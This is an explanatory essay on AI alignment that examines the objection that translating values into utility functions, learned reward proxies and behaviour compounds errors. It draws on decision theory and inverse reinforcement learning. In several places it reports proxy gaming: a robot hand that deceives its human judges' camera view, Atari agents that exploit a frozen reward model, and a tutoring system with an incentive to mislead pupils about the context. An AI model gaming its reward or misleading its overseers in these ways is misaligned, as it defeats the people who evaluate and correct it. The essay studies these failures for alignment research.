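# Specifying values through utility functions and learned proxies: how errors build up, and the alternatives

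## The steps from values to behaviour, and the objection to them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. In one common plan, researchers describe what people value as a mathematical function, estimate that function from evidence such as people's choices, train a measurable stand-in for it, and then have an AI system look for actions that score well on the stand-in. Critics answer that each of these translations is a fragile approximation and that a chain of them fails worse than any one would alone. "Stacked-abstraction objection" is a convenient label for this criticism, not an established name. The criticism has no standard statement. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have argued for different parts of it, and they disagree about what follows from it.

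### The chain and its terms

Values are what a person or group cares about, before anyone has written it down formally. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A reward function is the numerical signal that a learning system learns to collect, usually step by step, such as a point each time a game character picks up a coin. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) treats utility functions, reward functions, loss functions and preference orderings as equivalent. Utility and reward functions play similar roles in a program, but a utility function rates how the world turns out, while a reward function rates what the training process can detect along the way.

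Designers do not have the utility function itself, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable or learned stand-in for it. A reward model is a proxy in the form of a trained network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. A policy is a system's rule for acting, which maps what has happened so far to the next action or to a probability for each possible action. An optimiser is any process that searches for options that score highly on some objective, such as a training algorithm that adjusts a policy or a finished system that compares plans before it acts. Optimisation pressure is how hard the optimiser searches.

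Regret measures what a bad objective costs. Write U(x) for the true value of an option x, and P(x) for its score on the proxy. A perfect optimiser of the proxy picks the option with the highest P; call it p. Then

regret = (highest U(x) among the available options) − U(p).

If a driver takes a route worth 6 to the passenger when a route worth 10 was available, the regret is 4. The size of a proxy's errors does not determine the regret. A proxy can be wrong about most options and cause no regret, as long as the option it ranks first is the best one. A single error can cause a large regret if it makes the proxy rank a poor option first, even when the proxy is right about nearly everything else.

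The chain has three steps: from values to a utility function, from the utility function to a proxy, and from the proxy to behaviour. Suppose a school asks an AI system to choose its tutoring plan. Teachers, pupils and parents care about understanding, confidence, honesty and much else that nobody has put into a formula, and a plan's true worth is its worth by those values. The designers infer a utility function from the school's past decisions. The system cannot observe understanding directly, but it has test marks and attendance records, which may make a plan look better or worse than the inferred function would rate it with full information. The designers train a model on such records, and its predictions are the learned proxy. The table gives invented scores for four plans, where higher is better.

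| Plan | True worth | Inferred utility | Utility as the sensors show it | Learned proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed teaching | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Steady practice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Test drill | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaking the answers | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

In the step from proxy to behaviour, the system chooses a plan using only the last column. This step has no column of its own.

### Why researchers turned to learned objectives

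Atari games keep a score and board games have a winner, so a researcher can use the score or the win as the objective for a learning algorithm. Tasks such as answering email or running a business have no built-in objective like this. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed that users often have only an implicit understanding of such tasks, and that some intentions may have no precise formal statement.

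The roboticist Anca Dragan (2024), in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, described the same difficulty from her years of work on self-driving cars at Waymo. She did not know how to write down what makes passengers comfortable, or when a car may cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes the right thing to do. She also worried about a robot that is told to clean a room and finds a carefully built house of cards there. She said researchers used to pretend that the robot would already have a correct reward function to maximise.

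The essay *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) holds that building a utility function into an agent by hand is extremely hard or impossible once the goal and the environment are complex enough, so any such agent will have to learn one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a complete utility function impossible in principle, because no physical computer could evaluate every possibility. That seems too strong, since a short rule such as "count the coins" can score outcomes that nobody has listed. The difficulty is finding a rule that agrees with what people care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws a parallel with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for a worker whose actions the employer can only partly observe.

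Researchers got around this problem by having the system learn the objective. The idea has its roots in revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers people's goals from their behaviour. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors with popularising that method, which is now standard. In 2018 Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a research programme based on it, called reward modelling. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, a reward model learns from the feedback, and the agent trains on the rewards the model produces. All three steps happen concurrently. The design separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

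Leike and colleagues had practical reasons for separating the reward model from the policy. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, needs so many attempts that no person could comment on each one; an agent may take weeks of real time to learn an Atari game. A reward model can supply the missing feedback. The learning algorithm also works out which actions led to a good result, so the user doesn't have to. When something goes wrong, researchers can check whether the reward model or the policy is at fault.

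The programme rests on two assumptions. One is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, much as networks learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. The other is that for many tasks people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. The second assumption is plausible, but judging a result can still be hard. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

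Leike and colleagues also gave a short argument that the right reward function exists. If an agent is rewarded only for histories in which it behaves as it should, and at least one such history is possible, then an optimal agent will behave well. The argument is valid but proves little, because someone still has to know which histories those are. Leike and colleagues also left open whether a real network could represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases. They offered reward modelling as a line of research that would show whether the approach scales, not as a plan that would achieve alignment if people carried it out.

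Developers adopted the approach anyway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and a reward model learns to imitate their judgements. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the primary strategy for preparing language models for release. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied the failures of reward learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, but Lukas Fluri still described reward learning as the go-to method in a summary of that work.

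*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. By its count, 87% use utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 79% never define values. The sample favours this result because it was drawn from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human preferences. The text also reports average agreement between annotators of around 85%, while the figures in the paper's own table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 84% of the time on utility maximisation, so that count is among the more reliable ones. According to a research brief from IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich, most AI systems in wide use also rest on the assumption that behaviour in line with people's preferences will be in line with their values.

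Learning the objective did not solve the problem, though the problem has changed. By 2024, Dragan no longer worried that a robot would fail to grasp what a house of cards means to its owner, since Google's language model Gemini could work that out. She worried that developers had no reliable way to extract this knowledge from the model and optimise for it, so they kept training reward models from feedback. She thought asking the model what people want was promising, but the answers still flipped when she changed the wording of a question.

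### The objection in six premises

The objection is easiest to examine as a list, since a reader may accept some of its premises and reject others.

1. **Values do not translate exactly into a utility function.** A utility function puts any two outcomes in order or rates them equal. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in denying that liberty, mercy, loyalty and other basic values share a scale on which such an order could rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a more cautious claim, that utility functions neglect the possibility of values with no common measure. The premise asserts only that the translation is inexact. A function could leave out part of what people care about and still rank tutoring plans well enough for a school.

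2. **Nobody can read the function off behaviour without assumptions that may be false.** A person who picks one answer over another may be acting on a deep commitment or a passing whim, or may have misread the options, and as Spizzirri points out, the record of the choice looks the same in each case. People also choose things as a means to something else. A parent who keeps asking for higher test marks may care about the marks only as a sign of learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small constructed example, that reward learning can blend what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means, and that even a slight blend can lead to severe misalignment. The proof establishes that this can happen. It gives no idea how often it does.

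3. **A proxy learned from finite sensors misses part of the function.** Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that researchers tried to train to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who saw only flat images of the scene. It learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object instead of moving towards it, because on the screen the two looked alike. They class this kind of failure as tractable, which seems fair: a second camera angle would probably have exposed the trick. It is less clear what the second camera would be for a task whose results nobody can judge well.

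4. **Hard optimisation finds the places where the proxy is wrong.** A reward model may be accurate on its training data and poor elsewhere, and a policy that chases high scores can move into the poorly covered cases. Such a difference between the cases a proxy learned from and the cases it later meets is a distribution shift. Fluri and colleagues show that low error in training can therefore go with large regret. In an example from Fluri's summary, a chatbot's reward model learns to mark down harmful answers but has hardly ever seen one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and may rate it highly by mistake. The mathematics concerns the worst case, and the summary cautions that real networks often do better. There is also experimental support. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result in which researchers froze a reward model for Atari games and trained a new agent on it: the predicted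 reward rose while the actual game score plummeted. With continuing feedback, people can correct such loopholes as they appear. The general pattern goes by the name of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it the target.

5. **The errors build on one another.** This is the premise that makes the objection one about a stack, and its direct support is thin. Spizzirri argues that the known remedies for three philosophical difficulties undermine each other, so that the difficulties are worse together than singly. But these are difficulties about values in general and not errors handed on from one step to the next, and he grants that he has not proved that every possible remedy must fail. The forum post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* compares a series of optimisers, each created by the one before, to a game of telephone in which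 the message drifts further at every turn. Its author later called the post "pretty confused". Leike and colleagues put the matter as an open question. They had in mind a scheme in which one trained agent helps people to judge the next, and they allowed that mistakes might grow from agent to agent or that good design might dampen them. Errors in a chain can add up, multiply or cancel, depending on how the steps connect.

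6. **Some other method avoids enough of this to be preferable.** One candidate is direct specification, which means stating or training the wanted behaviour without first building a separate utility function or reward model. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, complains that capturing what people want in an objective "introduces indirection" and would cut out the middleman. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, on which the people affected have agreed. Removing a component does not by itself satisfy the premise. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a language model on people's comparisons with no separate reward model, but as Smart and colleagues note, it still depends on preference data, and so on whatever those comparisons fail to reveal.

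### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Many of the people who built or studied the chain accept at least the weak conclusion, that it needs safeguards. Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent's behaviour depends on its reward model in a way that is "potentially very fragile". Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix and those that no version of RLHF could fully fix. For the second group, they recommend either using a different method or compensating with other safety measures. They also want several redundant protections, so that safety doesn't depend on any single one.

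The strong conclusion is that developers should abandon the chain from values to behaviour. Turner thinks any approach that aims an agent at a supposedly error-proof grading scheme is doomed, and Eckersley's subtitle is "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-level abilities). Spizzirri rejects reliance on any fixed formal object, whether a reward function or a written set of principles. He objects to specifications that have stopped responding to their effects, not to specification itself. He thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision, but dangerous for an autonomous system that changes the world for which people wrote the specification.

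The weak conclusion, that safeguards are needed, depends on very little of the list. It holds if the proxy misses something and hard optimisation exploits the gap, even if values fit a utility function perfectly and errors never compound. The strong conclusion, that the approach should be replaced, also requires a comparison with the alternatives, because any replacement must also turn values that nobody has fully written down into behaviour, and it may lose just as much on the way. That comparison depends a good deal on whether errors compound. If they grow from step to step, removing a step could help more than improving it, but if they mostly stay small or cancel out, repairs may be enough.

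## The utility function as a description of values

The main mathematical support for describing values with a utility function is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It proves only that numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. People sometimes cite it as proof of a broader claim, that any rational person or sufficiently intelligent machine has a utility function.

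### What the theorem proves

The theorem is about preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes a probability, so a certain outcome is just a gamble with one possible result. The preferences have to meet four axioms, which the AI researcher Abram Demski states roughly like this:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other. The person prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
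- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as before, and replacing it with something better improves the gamble.

If someone's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a function that gives every outcome a number, such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Peterson also proves the converse in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, that anyone who ranks gambles this way meets the axioms.

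The numbers come from the person's attitude to risk. Suppose a head teacher thinks mixed teaching is the best tutoring plan and leaking the answers is the worst. We can assign the best plan a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Continuity guarantees some probability at which she is indifferent between steady practice for certain and a gamble that gives mixed teaching with that probability and leaked answers otherwise. If that probability is 0.8, steady practice has a utility of 0.8. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so the function is unique only up to its scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. We can therefore say that one improvement is twice as large as another, but not that one plan is twice as good as another.

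The theorem's proof is undisputed, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote it out in a form that a computer can check line by line. But the theorem applies only to preferences that meet its conditions, and it doesn't show that anyone's preferences do. Preferences that meet the conditions can also be bad. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone.

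### Two careers and a small pay rise

Completeness is the axiom that seems to describe people least well. Suppose a graduate has two job offers, one as a music teacher and one as a civil engineer. She has thought about them for months and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £500 a year for the teaching job would make her prefer it. She would rather have the teaching job with the extra money than without it, but she still can't rank it against the engineering job.

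No single number per job can represent this. Suppose one job has a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it. She prefers neither teaching nor engineering to the other, so their numbers must be equal. The better-paid teaching job must have a higher number than the ordinary one, and so a higher number than engineering. She would then have to prefer the better-paid teaching job to engineering, but she does not.

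Two scores per job can represent her preferences. One score emphasizes security and the other vocation, and she prefers one job to another only when it scores higher on both. Engineering might score 8 and 6, teaching 6 and 8, and better-paid teaching 6.1 and 8.1. The pay rise improves teaching on both scores without lifting it above engineering on both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls such cases preferential gaps and lists several formal tools that can represent them, including reward functions with more than one component.

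Another explanation of the example is that one career may really be better for her and she does not know which. A £500 pay rise could easily leave her still uncertain, and a utility function could still describe what she would want if she knew more. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states a more general hypothesis, that with enough time and resources for reflection a person's values would converge on some utility function, but nobody has run that experiment. Her choices alone cannot show whether her preferences have a gap or she has not yet found the answer, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental papers as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

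Some philosophers argue that a rational person cannot have gaps in her preferences, because a trader could exploit them. Suppose the graduate holds the better-paid teaching offer. The trader proposes a swap for the engineering job, and since she does not prefer the offer she has, she may accept. The trader then proposes a swap for the ordinary teaching job, and she may accept again, which leaves her £500 a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive form of this "money-pump" argument. They also give Elliott Thornley's reply that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an offer that is worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the better-paid teaching job in the first swap, so the rule blocks the second. To follow the rule, she has to remember past offers, but she does not need a complete ranking. I think this defeats the argument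 as a proof that rationality requires completeness.

### Values that depend on the context

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat such gaps as one fault in a larger approach they call preferentist. It combines four theses: (1) human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent; (2) rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build AI systems to do the same; (3) aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and (4) aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. Most alignment methods assume at least two of these.

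Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in stages: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. The weighing can vary between situations, and it can leave some options unranked. A utility function records only the result of the weighing, so it is little help in predicting how someone would weigh a new case.

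Shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained agents form values, goes further and treats values as contextual influences on decisions. Rewards form habits of thought, each most active in situations like the ones that formed it. If that is right, the habits can't be combined into one utility function with fixed weights. The hypothesis is speculative, but people do seem to weigh things differently as parents than as employees.

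An obvious fix is to have the function score an outcome together with its context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why this can backfire. Suppose a tutoring system earns reward for drilling in exam week and for open-ended discussion the rest of the year, and drilling earns more. A system that adds up reward over the whole year has an incentive to persuade pupils that they are always in exam week. Its preferences depend on the context but are still complete, and they rank some contexts above others. The proposed remedy is to make preferences complete only within a given schedule of contexts, with no ranking between schedules. The system would then tutor as well as it could in each context without trying to change which one it was in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build this at scale.

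Their broader alternative is to use standards suited to social roles. A general-purpose assistant would be judged by a shared idea of what a good assistant does. They call their arguments brief and not decisive, and they accept that utility functions may suit narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other. That concession is important because much of what people ask AI systems to do is narrow.

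### Doubts about independence

Independence also has critics. Suppose a parent has one concert ticket and two children, Ann and Ben. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose one of them, because a toss is fair. Independence rules out this preference, since it requires a gamble between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as each of them. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, lists a similar preference among his own values. He would rather two people each have an expected benefit of one unit than one have an expected benefit of two units and the other have none.

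A defender of the axiom can reply that the example describes the outcomes too coarsely. Ann getting the ticket after a fair toss is a different outcome from Ann getting it because her parent picked her. This reply saves independence, but if any difference in how an outcome came about makes it a new outcome, the axiom rules out very little.

The usual argument for independence is that once a coin has landed, the side that did not come up should stop mattering. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, questions this argument, denying that a rational agent has to stop caring about what would have happened had it observed something else. For example, a reliable predictor might toss a fair coin and ask for $50 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $1 million, but only to someone who it predicts would have paid on tails. Paying after tails just loses $50,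 but before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $499,975 on average.

The case undermines the argument that each branch of a gamble should be judged in isolation. It does not refute the axiom, because someone who compares whole policies by expected utility will decide to pay. Garrabrant similarly concludes only that rational agents don't need to have utility functions, though they may have them.

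### What a reward function cannot express

Reward functions are more restricted than utility functions. The standard kind is scalar, meaning that it produces one number at a time, and Markovian, meaning that the number depends only on the current state and action. The value of a whole history is a discounted sum:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is a state, a is an action, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Even keeping a promise is hard to reward in this form unless the current state records that someone made one.

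Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out what such functions leave out. They require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one first. The ranking of imperfect policies matters because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum. Finding a reward that only makes one chosen policy optimal is trivial, at least if that policy always responds to a state in the same way.

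Their result on multiple objectives is that a single reward can combine several others only as a weighted sum. Suppose a tutor has ten hours to divide between two pupils, each hour produces one unit of progress, and the school cares only about whichever pupil gains least. Giving all ten hours to either pupil is equally bad, and giving each pupil five is better. A weighted sum that scores the two lopsided plans equally must give both pupils the same weight, so it also gives the even split the same score. No weighted sum can therefore reproduce the school's ranking, even though that ranking is clear.

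Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A utility function can capture this preference, for example by taking the square root of the total reward, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce this kind of transformation across all possible histories when γ is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. They also consider instructions about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. But if an instruction really depends on what is possible, no single reward function expresses it in every environment.

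*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) identifies a further limit and illustrates it with a procrastinator. Each day the agent can play, for a reward of 0.5, or work, for a reward of 0.3. It discounts play steeply (γ = 0.5) and work only slightly (γ = 0.9). The total discounted reward is 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing one day and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing two days first. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same calculation and puts off work again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

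Pitis proves that there is a general problem with combining objectives that are each consistent on their own. When the objectives can have different discount rates, no combined preference can at once satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, stay consistent over time, and be indifferent whenever every individual objective is indifferent. A household robot faces this problem when it serves a couple and one partner is more patient than the other. Pitis's solution is to let the reward depend on the past, which takes only one extra parameter per objective.

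These theorems are about rewards and don't apply to richer objectives. Researchers already have algorithms for many tasks that involve several objectives or risk aversion. The Markovian restriction also matters less for a reward model that scores a chatbot's complete answer, because the model takes the whole text as input, though it still produces a single score. Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a scalar, Markovian function to their data, whether or not the person's preferences have that form. They leave open how much regret the best such approximation can cause.

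### Replies on behalf of utility functions

One reply is that a utility function over whole histories can represent any behaviour. Heitzig takes any deterministic program and gives a score of 1 to whatever it does in response to each input and 0 to everything else, so the program maximises that score. The same construction works for a person who breaks every axiom and for a machine that does nothing.

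The reply is correct but almost uninformative. The function comes from observed behaviour, so it cannot predict new behaviour, and it gives a person's mistakes the same top score as her considered choices. Heitzig adds that matching the output of a maximiser is different from being one. Such functions are hard to exclude by requiring the utility function to be sensible. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried several restrictions and found a counterexample to each. Requiring the function to be simple fails because human values are complex, and limiting it to the present state of the world fails because people also care about the past.

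A better reply is that a utility function may be a useful approximation. It is compact, while a list of every comparison a person would make would be enormous and give little guidance in new cases. Another commenter on the same post argues that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so replacing them with a consistent approximation may lose little. This argument is reasonable for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since she would prefer another option to whichever one she gets. It is less convincing when preferences have gaps. A system can respect the graduate's gap by describing both jobs and leaving the decision to her. If it treats the gap as a tie, £500 is enough to make it start steering her towards teaching.

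Neth shows that little of the later argument about the danger of optimising a bad proxy depends on there being one true utility function. His model of what happens when a system maximises a proxy needs at most a family of functions that differ only in scale and zero point, which is all that von Neumann and Morgenstern offered. One of his conditions for proxy failure needs only a ranking of outcomes, and the ranking can have gaps. For example, someone may be unable to rank teaching against engineering but still rank both above destitution.

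The part of the first premise that still holds is that more data cannot remove some errors. Suppose researchers ask the graduate about each pair of jobs equally often and make her choose every time. She always picks better-paid teaching over ordinary teaching, and she picks engineering half the time whenever it is an option. A common model gives each job one score and sets the odds of choosing one job over another to the exponential of the difference between their scores. Even with unlimited answers, the best fit has her picking better-paid teaching over engineering 68% of the time instead of 50%, and over ordinary teaching 82% of the time instead of 100%. A system that maximised the fitted score would recommend the better-paid teaching job every time. More answers would make the researchers more certain of the same wrong numbers, but giving each job a second score would let them represent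 her preferences exactly.

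## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

Even if the graduate's preferences had no gaps, so that a utility function could describe them exactly, researchers would still have to work out which function it was, mostly from her behaviour. The standard tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers often use the method only to copy an expert's skill, and any reward function that produces good imitations is enough for that, but learning what the expert cares about requires finding the expert's actual reward function.

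### From choices to rewards

The researchers record a person's choices and assume a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person with any given reward function would act. They then look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable under that model. In the Boltzmann model, people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(option i) = exp(β × rᵢ) / [exp(β × r₁) + exp(β × r₂) + …]

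Here rᵢ is the reward of option i, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The model that gave each of the graduate's jobs a single score is this model with two options.

Suppose a commuter takes the train on 73 days out of 100 and the bus on the other 27. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, so β times the difference between the two rewards is about 1. If β is 1, the train is better by one unit, and if β is 2, it is better by half a unit. Her choices alone are not enough to tell whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or a weak one and chooses carefully. This is harmless for one person, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. It matters when researchers assume the same β for everyone and compare people, because someone who chooses carelessly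 will then appear to have weak preferences.

When choices come in a sequence, an action matters mostly for what it leads to, so researchers replace the reward in the formula with the action's long-run value. This is the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes the action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Researchers must then also assume how far ahead she looks and how she thinks the world works. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists two other common models. One assumes that people always act optimally, and the other assumes that they pursue reward while keeping their actions as random as possible. All three models are much simpler than real human behaviour, and Skalse and Abate cite a study that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with such models.

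Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the Boltzmann model of a person's choices is correct and data is unlimited, researchers can recover a reward function that ranks every policy as she would. Her mistakes help, because how often she picks the second-best and third-best options shows how she compares them. Someone who always took the best option would never reveal this. The guarantee holds only in the environment where the researchers observed her, because her behaviour there gives no information about rewards for events that could not happen there.

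### The chess player who loses

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) dropped the assumption that researchers know how a person gets from her goals to her actions. The paper calls this process her planner, which includes her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that her planner and reward function produce together.

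A chess player who always makes the move most likely to lose could be an expert who wants to lose. She could also want to win but have a planner that always picks the worst move, and her games would be the same.

The trick also works for an ordinary weak player who loses most of her games because she looks only one move ahead and takes whatever piece she can. One explanation of her moves combines a reward function R, which favours winning, with a short-sighted planner p. Another combines the opposite reward function, −R, with a planner −p, which reverses any reward function before doing what p would do with it. The two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) produces the same moves as p(R). The table adds two more explanations that fit every game she will ever play.

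| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak player | To win | Looks one move ahead | Warn her about traps |
| Contrary player | To lose | Reverses her goal, then looks one move ahead | Help her lose faster |
| Indifferent player | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that outputs her moves | Nothing in particular |
| Contented player | To make exactly the moves she makes | Always does what she wants | Leave her alone |

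The contented player is again Heitzig's construction. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function, some planner would produce her moves. Watching more games cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every position. No compromise is safe either, because whatever an AI system does on her behalf, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

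When explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces her moves, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that plays those moves. The indifferent and contented players need little more than that program, so they are among the simplest explanations. The contrary player needs only a couple more minus signs than the weak player, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether she wants to win or to lose.

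These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could always invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, plausibly but without proof, that any sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

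In physics, a tie like this would be harmless. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that when two theories make identical predictions, people can use either. But an assistant acting for the chess player can't treat the explanations in the table as interchangeable, because they predict the same moves but imply different ways to help her.

### How accurate the model has to be

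In practice, researchers usually assume that the planner follows some version of the Boltzmann model, knowing that this is only roughly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a roughly right model gives a roughly right reward function. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 when they match.

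Their negative result covers any problem in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model of human behaviour, any set of observed actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters (the numbers that define the reward function) is more than half the largest possible. If the parameters can take any value, the error has no limit.

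Hong and colleagues construct a bias that is concentrated exactly where the data are. Suppose actions range from 0 to 1, and a single parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high actions earn more. The researchers see one action, near 1, and infer a high θ. But the person follows their assumed model only when θ is at least 0.001. Below that, a quirk makes her a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny window around the one they saw. If the window is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes her behaviour overall, but it makes a θ near 0 the best explanation of that action. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice, which seems right, because real biases don't depend on which actions a researcher will record.

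Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single setting of the reward parameters fits the data best under the true model of the person. The other is strong log-concavity, which they require of both the real behaviour and the assumed model. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding. Under these assumptions,

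expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the situations the person actually meets. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. Strictly, a better model lowers the limit and need not lower the error every time.

The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence from misjudging how much a person discounts the future. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their formula allows a divergence of up to 400. By comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to four actions has a divergence of only about 1.4 when applied to someone who always picks the same one. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing for patient people, and the experiments matter more.

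Hong and colleagues first simulated people in three small grid worlds. An agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal with a higher value, which the researchers had to infer. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated the slipping, and others were short-sighted. The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In each case, a small error in the model of the person came with a small error in the inferred reward.

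For human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect pilot, and as they mixed in more of the imitated human policy, the inferred landing site became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but in both environments they already knew the form of the reward function and had to infer only one number. They also improved their model by mixing in the very policy it was meant to approximate, which nobody has when studying an unfamiliar person.

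Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward function. They object that in most real cases many reward functions fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. They also reject the distance between parameters as a measure of error, because a reward of 0.001 for winning is very close to a reward of −0.001, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

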